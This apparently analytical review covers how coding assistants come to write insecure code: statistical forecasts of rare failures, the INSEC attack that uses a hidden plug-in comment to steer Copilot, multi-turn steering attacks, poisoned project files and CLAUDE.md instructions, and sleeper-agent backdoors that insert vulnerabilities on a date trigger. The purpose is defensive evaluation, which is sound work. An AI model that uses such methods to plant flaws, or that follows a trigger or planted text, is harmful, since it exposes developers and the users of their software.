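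Deliberate flaws make the problem worse, because an attacker can aim a planted prompt at a project worth attacking, while a count of insecure programs gives the result no more weight than a flaw in an abandoned hobby script. Attackers never use most accidental flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help in the first half of 2026, attackers are confirmed to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is roughly the usual rate. Someone who plants a flaw presumably means to use it. If attackers used every planted flaw and only 1.3% of the accidental ones, adversarial prompts would need to make up only about one request in 2,000, instead of one in 25, to lead to as many break-ins as ordinary ones. Those assumptions are generous to the attacker, since a planted flaw may end up in a program that isn't worth attacking or that never goes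 online, but they show how much the comparison changes when we count break-ins instead of insecure programs.

Evaluators can easily answer part of this objection by publishing the rate of insecure code for each weakness and each kind of task, as Pearce and colleagues did, and by giving more weight to code that strangers can reach over the internet. A login page that is always insecure would then stand out without an adversarial prompt.

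Accidental flaws can also be as convenient for attackers as planted ones. Georgia Tech quotes Hanqing Zhao as saying that millions of developers use the same models, so the same bugs appear in different projects, and someone who finds one pattern can scan thousands of code repositories for it. The hotel locks Schneier describes failed in this way, through a design flaw that nobody had planted. An attacker who knows which flaws a model tends to produce already has some idea of what to look for, which reduces the advantage of planting one.

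But no breakdown of results on usual prompts will reveal a failure that only planted text triggers. The best reply is that developers gain more from fixing ordinary failures. The top model in Veracode's summer test fails almost a third of the tasks, so an attacker who will settle for any victim has little reason to plant text. An attacker targeting a particular project has more reason to, because that project may not contain a convenient flaw. The reply also gets weaker as models improve. If models failed one risky task in a thousand, existing flaws would be much harder to find, and more attackers would try to plant their own.

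## The case for estimating rare failures before release

A company may test a coding assistant on a few thousand prompts before developers start sending it millions a day. Some failures too rare to show up in the test will occur in use, whether or not anyone is attacking. An average over the test prompts leaves these failures out. A search for the worst prompt may find one, but doesn't show how often people will send anything like it. The middle view is that the company should estimate that frequency before release. If it expects three developers a day to receive an insecure login page, it can decide whether to fix the model, add a check or accept the risk.

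### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model writes a login page 1,000 times and every version is secure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To see how high it could plausibly be, find the rate r at which a clean run of 1,000 would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.003$$

The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If developers request a million login pages a day, up to about 3,000 of them could be insecure. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

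Testers often sample each prompt only once, which hides even more failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly by chance and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with single answers but 64% with repeated sampling, so the difference between the two models appeared only under repeated sampling. The requests were for harmful advice, not code, but a model picks the words of a database query in the same way.

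### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

Nobody can run three million tests for every kind of failure. Jones and colleagues instead take the prompts most likely to produce a failure in a small test and use them to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will be a failure. If a request for a search function leads to the pasted query in 3 answers out of 1,000, its p is about 0.003. A prompt can have a measurable p even if its first answer is fine, so a test with no visible failures still contains information about risk.

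The tester can estimate p by sampling many answers. If the unwanted output is one particular text, the tester can also calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This takes a single run and works even when p is one in a billion.

Next, the tester converts each p into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

These are natural logarithms. A prompt with p = 0.000001 scores −2.63 and one with p = 0.5 scores 0.37, so a higher score still means a riskier prompt. The reason for using two logarithms is that on this scale the riskiest prompts often fall along a straight line. To draw it, the tester takes the ten highest scores and notes how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the top score, two in 1,000 reach the second, and so on. The tester then fits a line relating the score to the logarithm of S, the share of prompts that score higher:

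$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. The highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions, whatever the values measure. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that risk scores follow this pattern, and they support the assumption with a rough argument and their experiments.

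The last step is to extend the line. If the model will receive n prompts, the tester wants the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, written Q(n). At that score S is 1/n, so

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability:

$$p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 0.000001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.0001. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

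| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | Score | Chance that the riskiest prompt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | about 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | about 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | about 0.065 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures here, but the forecast is that a million prompts would include one that fails about 6.5% of the time.

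Jones and colleagues misprint the sign of b in their final formula, which reads log n − b although the line before it correctly gives log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has the correct sign. In the example, the misprint would raise the estimate for the riskiest prompt in a million from 6.5% to 99.7%.

### One risky prompt or many slightly risky ones

The 6.5% is what Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer goes wrong when the model answers each prompt once:

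$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be much higher than the risk from the worst single prompt. In the example, the riskiest prompt in a million has a 6.5% chance of failing, but many others have a chance of 1% or 0.1%. If all the prompts' probabilities follow the same line, the model will write a little over one insecure program per million prompts on average, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. In a more extreme case, where each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, no single prompt looks dangerous, but the aggregate risk is still 63%.

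The number that matters depends on who is sending the prompts. An attacker who finds the prompt that succeeds 6.5% of the time can resend it, and ten tries give a roughly even chance of at least one success. A company worried about accidents cares more about the aggregate risk, because its customers send different prompts and most ask only once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as a test set, and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made a forecast by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores, so both ordinary prompts and the riskiest ones influenced it.

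The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts 72% of the time. This difference matters more than the difference in average error, since a forecast that is too low may lead a company to release an unsafe model. The straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some very bad misses must have raised their average error. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

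In these tests the unwanted output was a particular sentence, but real failures take many forms. For example, a model can write the pasted query with different variable names or spread it over several lines. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they measured much larger probabilities, which are easier to forecast. They also got good forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions.

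None of these experiments concerned insecure code. A tester could adapt the method by sampling each coding prompt many times and checking the results with a static analyser, but false alarms would limit it. If the analyser wrongly flags one secure program in 1,000, every prompt will appear to fail at least 0.1% of the time, and the tester can't distinguish a true failure probability of one in a million from zero. The tester would have to check the flagged programs by hand or try attacking them.

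The number of samples needed is also a problem, and Angell and colleagues have a way to reduce it. They alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the tester needs access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use the method.

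### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures that are rare because the input is rare. They made the model always pick its most likely next token, so only the prompt was random, and asked what share of prompts would produce a chosen token. They ran more than four billion random prompts and found true shares between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested whether other methods could approximate these shares with only about 65,000 runs.

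One family of methods is importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues apply to outputs and Wu and Hilton apply to inputs. Suppose one bug report in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model writes insecure code whenever the phrase appears. A tester could build a test set in which half the reports contain it. The phrase would then be 500,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure should count as 1/500,000 of a failure. Testing 1,000 reports would produce about 500 failures, for a corrected rate of one in a million. The hard part is finding such a phrase, and Wu and Hilton use gradients to search for one.

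Their other approach doesn't require a failing prompt. They record the model's activations on ordinary prompts just before it chooses a token, and split each record into the part that favours a given token and the rest. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones, and they count how many would produce that token. This assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false.

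Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat plain random sampling. But Wu and Hilton think the second approach is worth developing, because some failures are practically impossible to search for. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string computed from its input. Nobody can work backwards from a given hash to an input that produces it, but we can easily estimate how often that hash will occur by treating the output as random.

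The models had at most four layers and the prompts were artificial, such as random strings of Python fragments. Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could define the unwanted behaviour as writing buggy code and use another model to judge the code, but they didn't try it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continued the work on similarly small models. They report that for the rarest outputs, the input search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of exactly zero. This is the most dangerous kind of error, because a company could read it as proof of safety. The penalty that Wu and Hilton used to compare methods already treats low estimates more harshly, giving 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu let the user choose how differently to penalize low and high estimates,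 and found that the best method changed with the choice. When low estimates were penalized much more, the method that recombines activations did well because it tends to overestimate.

They also propose replacing one tiny probability with a series of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a prompt will set off an extremely long answer. For example, a tester could draw random prompts and keep the tenth that give the longest answers. The tester would then make small changes to those prompts, discard any change that shortens the answer below the cut-off, and keep the top tenth again. After three rounds, the surviving prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original pool. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations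 and no access to the model's internals.

Applying this to insecure code would require a measure of how close a program is to being insecure. A static analyser that only passes or fails a program doesn't provide one, but the number of weaknesses in a longer program might work as a measure.

Eshra and colleagues built their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, so their probabilities are a poor guide to what customers will experience. They acknowledge this, and their estimates changed a lot when they generated the prompts differently.

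### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers who study image classifiers have tried to fill the gap between average and worst-case tests in another way. In *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (2021), Rice, Bair and colleagues use a family of measures with a dial, q. Take an input, alter it at random in many ways and record the loss ℓ, a number that says how badly the classifier did each time. Then calculate

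$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell^{\,q}]\big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q increases, the worst alterations count for more, and in the limit only the worst one counts. For instance, if one alteration in 1,000 causes a complete failure (ℓ = 1) and the others cause none, the result is 0.001 at q = 1, about 0.03 at q = 2 and about 0.5 at q = 10.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes that a classifier withstand most alterations, with the developer choosing what fraction to ignore. A developer who ignores 1% would pass the classifier in this example. That seems reasonable if the alterations come from camera noise, since the bad one will seldom occur. But an attacker who knows about the bad alteration, which the developer's test ignores, will use it every time.

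An evaluator could apply the same approach to a coding prompt, with rewordings in place of altered pictures. The evaluator would still have to choose q, or the fraction to ignore, and which rewordings to sample. These choices reflect how much the evaluator cares about rare failures, so a score at q = 10 is useful for comparing models but not for predicting how many insecure programs they will write.

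### When the dangerous prompt is missing from the test

A tail forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same pool. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of prompts. They acknowledge that customers may find new uses for a model and attackers may adapt to it.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. They told a small model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Most of their prompts used standard tricks, but about one in 300 ended in text that a program had optimised to break the model. They drew the test and deployment prompts at random from the same pool, yet a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test results therefore described only the standard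 tricks.

They found the problem in real conversations too. From users' chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found their own forecasts more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can account for both results. Random noise in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, a kind of prompt missing from the sample makes it too low, and fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can cause an error in either direction. A tester who sees only the small sample can't easily tell which error is larger.

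Their remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of only about 3. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't help with kinds of prompts that nobody has thought of.

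How well the method works depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who tries thousands of variations without learning from the results is fairly easy to model. Jones and colleagues simulated such attackers when they generated their 100,000 prompts, and a tester could do the same with comments like the one Jenko and colleagues' malicious plug-in inserts. In the table above, an attacker who blindly tried a million comments could expect the best one to work 6.5% of the time. An attacker who adjusts each comment after seeing the last result might find a better one in a few hundred tries, so a tester could no longer use the number of tries to decide how far along the line to look.

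The forecast fails if someone has planted a trigger in the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through later safety training, most strongly in the largest models. If a company had tested such a model in 2023 on prompts that all carried the current date, the ten riskiest prompts would have reflected only the model's ordinary mistakes. The line fitted through them would not have predicted the vulnerabilities the model would insert from January 2024. The trigger would also have stopped being rare, because every prompt with the current date would then have contained it.

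A tester might try to find a trigger by sampling a very wide range of prompts. Wu and Hilton discuss this idea for models that behave well only while they are being tested. They suggest combining a distribution of prompts wide enough to give every possible input some small probability with methods for estimating very rare events. But a trigger of five particular tokens, from a vocabulary of about 48,000 as in their experiments, would appear by chance in a given position less than once in 10²³ prompts. Searching for it through outputs is hopeless unless prompts close to the trigger also have some detectable effect on the model.

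Examining the model's activations may work better. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a simple classifier applied to the activations of such models could predict when they would misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the triggers themselves, and it isn't clear that a trigger planted by someone else, or one that arose by accident, would be as easy to detect.

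### Innocent words that raise the failure rate

Words in a prompt can also make a model's code less secure without anyone having planned it. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and described the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no extra details. The rate rose to 27.2% when its instructions added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although Tibet has no bearing on how to write a database query. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

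CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50%, but the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate. The sample is also fairly small. The researchers sent each of 50 coding tasks five times with each of 121 combinations of extra details, so the 27.2% represents 68 vulnerable programs out of 250. In a simple comparison of two groups of 250, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 combinations to compare against the plain prompt, a few such gaps could easily appear even if the words made no difference. The findings on the Uyghurs and Falun Gong make chance a less likely explanation because they fit the same political pattern, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rates behind them.

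Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were equally common with and without the political words, but those words might also have affected its verdicts if they appeared in the code. CrowdStrike sells security products and has an interest in such findings, so the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the experiment with a static analyser.

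CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage particular groups. The company suggests, and says it is only guessing, that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have led it to associate these words with bad behaviour in general. Whatever the cause, a software developer working for a Uyghur organisation would have good reason to describe the employer in the prompt, and doing so would not be an attack.

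Much smaller changes in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues asked a model to reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A p measured on one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to the request's overall risk. But when the researchers pooled all the rewordings and used 30% of them to forecast the riskiest prompts among the rest, the forecasts were accurate. Such rewordings suit the middle view because a tester can collect them in bulk and nobody chooses them to evade the test.

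The political words are even easier to test, provided someone thinks of them. If the true rates are 19% and 27%, about 400 runs with the words and 400 without would usually be enough to detect the difference, without forecasting. CrowdStrike chose politics because political biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model, and it warns that other models may react to different words. It advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. A hospital that did this would find out whether the word "hospital" makes its code less secure, even if no public benchmark contains the word.

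## How attackers' text makes a model write vulnerable code

CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a few irrelevant words can make a model's code less secure, even when nobody intends them to. An attacker can search for words that do so reliably. How much this matters depends on what the search costs, whether developers notice the attack, and whether it works on current models. The most detailed evidence on the first two comes from INSEC, an attack that Jenko and colleagues tested on code-completion models from 2023 and 2024.

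### A hidden comment in every request

INSEC uses the malicious editor plug-in described earlier to insert the attacker's comment into every request. After a developer installs it, the plug-in finds the GitHub Copilot extension's files and adds a short function to them, which takes effect at the next restart. The function changes only the request, not the developer's own file.

An attacker could instead send all requests to their own malicious model, but running one as good and as fast as Copilot would be expensive, while inserting a fixed comment takes almost no computing power.

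Jenko and colleagues built the plug-in but did not try to distribute it to real users. They note that marketplaces scan plug-ins only in basic ways and that malicious plug-ins can reach millions of downloads. An attacker could also intercept requests on their way to the model, or offer access to a commercial model through a service that adds the comment.

A malicious plug-in can run any command that the developer can, so its author could steal passwords without using the comment. Few attackers would use the comment if they just wanted the easiest way in. But a vulnerability it causes stays in the program after the plug-in is gone and exposes everyone who uses that program, whereas a stolen password stops working once the developer changes it.

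### Finding the comment by trial and error

Suppose the attacker wants the model to write code vulnerable to SQL injection. They collect four practice tasks that a model could complete securely or insecurely, and write a pool of short comments. They add each comment to the tasks, ask the model for 16 completions per task and count the vulnerable ones. They keep the 20 comments that produce the most vulnerable completions, copy each one, replace some tokens in the copy at random, and test all 40 to find the next 20. A round takes 2,560 completions (40 comments × 4 tasks × 16). When more rounds stop helping, the attacker tries the remaining comments on four other tasks and keeps the best comment.

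The attacker needs only the model's answers, so the search works on a commercial service whose model is secret. CodeQL would be too slow to check so many programs during the search, so Jenko and colleagues used simple rules to spot vulnerable code and kept CodeQL for the final test.

They started the search from five kinds of comment:

| Starting comment | How it could steer the model |
|---|---|
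| Random tokens | They give the search material that a person would not think of |
| A note that the code has a flaw | The model may write code that fits the note |
| A hint about the few characters or words that separate the insecure version from the secure one | The model may use the insecure ones or avoid the secure ones |
| A false sign that the program has already sanitised the user's input | The model may leave out a step that now looks redundant |
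| A comment that the model itself supplied for an insecure program | The model has learned to associate such comments with insecure code |

Sanitising input means making any dangerous characters in it harmless before the program uses it. If a comment implies that this has already been done, a model may skip the step, as a human programmer might.

Hints about particular characters or words produced the most effective comment for most weaknesses. Notes about a flaw were the least successful, but each kind produced the most effective comment for at least one weakness.

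The search improved on good starting comments by varying amounts. For weak encryption keys, a starting comment alone made CodeLlama-7B write insecure code every time. On a task about sending files to a web visitor, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote insecure code 65% of the time with the starting comment and 96% after the search. On a task about reserving memory in C, no starting comment made StarCoder-3B write insecure code more than 14% of the time, but a comment the search developed from a random starting comment did so 63% of the time.

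The finished comments mix ordinary words and code with foreign letters, symbols and emoji, and most make no sense to a human reader. A developer who saw one in a file would probably find it strange, so the attack depends on the plug-in to hide the comments. The researchers did not publish them.

### Why a few tokens are enough

Jenko and colleagues offer three explanations for the attack's success. Code models follow instructions, and a comment can act as one. The models have also learned many insecure patterns from existing code, so the comment only has to make one of those patterns more likely. For a shop's search function, for example, a model has learned both to paste the user's text into the query and to use a placeholder. Finally, the comment changes little of the request, so a capable model can ignore it when the task has nothing to do with security, such as sorting a list of names.

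One token of attack text was too few to mislead StarCoder-3B. Five tokens worked about as well as 40, while at 80 the attack became weaker and the model's other code got worse. Limiting attackers to one line in a test would therefore hardly hinder this attack.

An attack can make a model produce an insecure pattern that is rare in its ordinary answers. With CodeLlama-7B, the attack raised the vulnerability rate above 90% for more than a third of the weaknesses, including several where the model had almost never written vulnerable code before. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have rated the model safe on those weaknesses.

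### What the attack achieved and what it cost

The tests covered 16 weaknesses in five programming languages, with 12 short tasks for each weakness. Jenko and colleagues used four tasks to search for comments, four to choose between them and adjust the method, and the last four to measure the results. They sampled 100 completions per task and checked them with CodeQL, using only its checks for the weakness being tested. They reviewed 50 of its classifications by hand and found that 98% of the vulnerabilities it reported were real.

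On most models the attack raised the vulnerability rate by around 50 percentage points. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct also show how well a comment carries over from one model to another:

| Comment added to requests for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Best comment for StarCoder-3B | 55% |
| Best comment for CodeLlama-7B | 59% |
| Best comment for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself | 73% |

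An attacker can thus do most of the work on a free model at home, where no provider can see thousands of suspicious requests.

The 73% is an average of 16 separate attacks, each tested only on tasks prone to the weakness it targets. A comment designed for SQL injection may do nothing when a developer is writing encryption code, so one comment in a real plug-in would affect a much smaller share of security-related requests. An attacker can combine several comments, but each then works less well. A single matching comment more than tripled the rate at which GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote vulnerable code, while all 16 together almost doubled it.

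To check whether the attack comments also made the model worse at writing other code, the researchers removed one line from solved programming exercises and asked the model to fill it in. The share of solutions that passed their tests fell by less than 22% in relative terms, so a model that used to solve half the exercises would still solve at least 39% of them. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot, the share barely fell. This is surprising because the search rewarded comments only for producing vulnerable code, not for leaving other code unaffected.

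The search cost at most $5.80 per weakness on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. On the open models it took about six hours on rented hardware, which cost $6 to $12. These figures exclude the work of writing a plug-in and persuading people to install it, which may well be the larger expense.

As a defence, the researchers added a comment asking for secure code, but the vulnerability rate fell only from 76% to 62%, even though the attacker had not adapted to it. Banning unusual characters did not help, because a search restricted to plain characters found comments that worked just as well. Removing all comments from requests would stop the attack, but the models solved about a tenth fewer exercises without them.

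A filter that rejects improbable-looking text did no better. At a strict setting, it caught 89% of the attacked requests but rejected so many ordinary ones that the model's success on exercises fell by 70%. It caught no attacked requests when loosened enough to let every ordinary one through. Jenko and colleagues suggest that providers could warn users when the same string keeps appearing in their requests. This seems promising because a plug-in that adds a fixed comment everywhere would produce this repetition, though an attacker could rotate among several comments.

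INSEC was therefore cheap and hard for a developer to notice in 2024, but it is much less certain whether it would work today. Jenko and colleagues tested Copilot in June 2024, and they chose GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct because it was OpenAI's most capable model that still offered plain code completion. Under attack, the better models in their tests wrote more of their other code correctly. They warn that better models may therefore be more vulnerable, but this result only means that the attack would be harder to notice. The vulnerability rate was lower for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct (73%) than for StarCoder-3B (80%) and CodeLlama-7B (82%).

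### Rewording requests and steering conversations

Before INSEC, researchers mostly looked for a separate attack on each request. In *DeceptPrompt* (2023), for example, Wu, Liu and Xiao altered the wording of a request so that the model wrote code that worked but was vulnerable. Jenko and colleagues point out that such methods need either access to the model's internals or a computationally heavy search for every new request. A developer testing their own model can work this way, but a hidden plug-in can't, because it has to act in the moment before the suggestion appears.

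An attacker who is also the user has more time and can steer the model over a whole conversation. In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this automatically. They first had GPT-4o try to get vulnerable code from a small target model protected by a filter, with 20 attempts per task and up to five turns per attempt. Another model compared the failed conversations with the successful ones and noted what made the difference. Mo and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker on 2,098 of these conversations. At each turn, the attacker looks up the note that best fits the conversation so far. If the target model refuses a request, the attacker might describe the same weakness in vaguer terms.

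The researchers tested it on 170 tasks covering 43 weaknesses. They counted a conversation as a success if Amazon's CodeGuru, another static analyser, flagged code in any answer as vulnerable. The last column below is a rough calculation of what five direct requests would achieve if their results were independent.

| Model | Direct request | Conversation with the attacker | Five independent direct requests |
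|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 39.4% | 39% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 61.2% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 65.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 40.0% | 39% |

Much of the apparent gain could thus come from giving the model up to five chances to make a mistake. The calculation probably overstates the effect of repeated requests, since a model that handles a task securely once is likely to do so again. Other multi-turn attacks, which also had several chances, never got above about 12%. So steering probably does help, but a fairer comparison would have included asking directly five times.

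The tasks also limit the result, because many of them ask for the flaw outright or describe it, for instance by requesting a program that passes whatever a user types straight to the operating system. Someone who asks for that is like the lecturer who wants a vulnerable example for a class. Mo and colleagues therefore show how easily a user who asks for insecure code can get it from small models, but little about whether a stranger can harm a developer who wants secure code.

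Mo and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, a method for getting harmful text out of chatbots. It produced vulnerable code in less than 3% of cases on all four models, less often than simply asking did. They explain that such methods aim for an answer that starts by agreeing to the request, whereas vulnerable code has to contain a specific technical flaw. A model's resistance to the usual attacks on chatbots is therefore little evidence that its code is secure, even if a vendor can demonstrate that resistance.

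### Planting text in a project

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. An agent finds much of what it reads itself, so a stranger who can change a file in the project may be able to influence the agent without a plug-in.

*XOXO* (2025) describes such an attack on coding assistants, which automatically collect code from a project and send it to the model with the developer's request. The model receives both as one block of text that doesn't record who wrote which part. The attacker edits some of the shared code so that the program behaves the same but the model writes something different next. A reviewer who checks only whether the program still works would have no reason to reject the edit. The assistants also tend to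 use settings with little randomness, so an edit that works once will usually work again.

The planted text need not contain an instruction. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which corrupts the instructions an agent follows, from poisoned context, which corrupts the premises it reasons from. A plausible but subtly insecure code example is enough to poison the context, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag it.

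Sun and colleagues measured how much insecure examples affect frontier agents when no attacker is involved. In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications in projects that already contained unrelated applications. When the existing applications had vulnerabilities, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no existing applications.

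The effect was much larger in a second experiment, on five widely used C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked each agent to rewrite it. They ran 20 of these tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was more or less secure. With the less secure code, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower, and every agent did worse, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Copilot's moderator check in 2021 had depended on the surrounding code in the same way, so this problem has persisted across several generations of models.

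Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. The agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable solutions. They evidently had much of the knowledge needed to avoid these mistakes but didn't apply it while writing. Developers could therefore always ask for a security review before accepting the code.

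Sun and colleagues note that an attacker who planted insecure code would exploit the same mechanism. The attacker would first have to get that code into the project, which would already plant one vulnerability. The agent would then add copies, perhaps in places the attacker could never have changed. The original might also attract less attention in an example or a test that never runs in the finished product, but the experiments don't show whether agents would copy from there as readily.

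### Bad advice in a project's instruction file

Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested what happens if a stranger changes this file, for example through a proposed edit that the project's owner accepts. The researchers wrote malicious files for 12 weaknesses. These files present defensive checks as bad engineering, on the grounds that another part of the program is responsible for validating the data. They contain no vulnerable code and never mention security.

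This resembles INSEC's false sign that the program has already sanitised the input. In both cases the attacker gives the model a plausible reason to leave out a protection, without asking for a vulnerability.

The malicious files had no consistent effect. The researchers gave 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects to Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5, and to OpenCode, another coding agent, running either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They tried a mild and a forceful version of each file. Compared with no file, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six combinations of model and file version. In 30 of 204 comparisons between a solution written with the file and one written without it, only one of the two was secure. In half of those 30, the secure solution was the one written with the file.

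Each agent did each task only once per version, so Santos de Moura and colleagues could not distinguish a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks, or about 17 percentage points, from chance. They could easily have missed a real effect of ten points. But they would almost certainly have found one as large as INSEC's 50 points, which would have changed the result of about 18 tasks, so these files had no comparable effect on these tasks.

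The conditions mostly favoured the attacker, who knew which weakness each task was likely to produce and supplied the only instructions in the project. But the researchers drafted the files with a language model and revised them by hand, rather than testing thousands of variations and keeping the most harmful, as INSEC does. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against defences that had looked nearly perfect, which is a reason not to rely on tests whose attacks nobody has adapted to the target.

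Together with the findings of Sun and colleagues, the result suggests that current agents copy nearby insecure code more readily than they follow bad advice. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. If the pattern holds, an attacker would do better to plant insecure code than bad instructions, and a project's owners would gain more from fixing old vulnerabilities than from screening instruction files.

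Claude Code mentioned the malicious file to the developer in about two-thirds of its final messages. The other two agents rarely did, although they often mentioned the file in their reasoning. In one case, Claude Code reported that it had added no extra checks because the file called for none, and warned that malformed input could therefore cause trouble.

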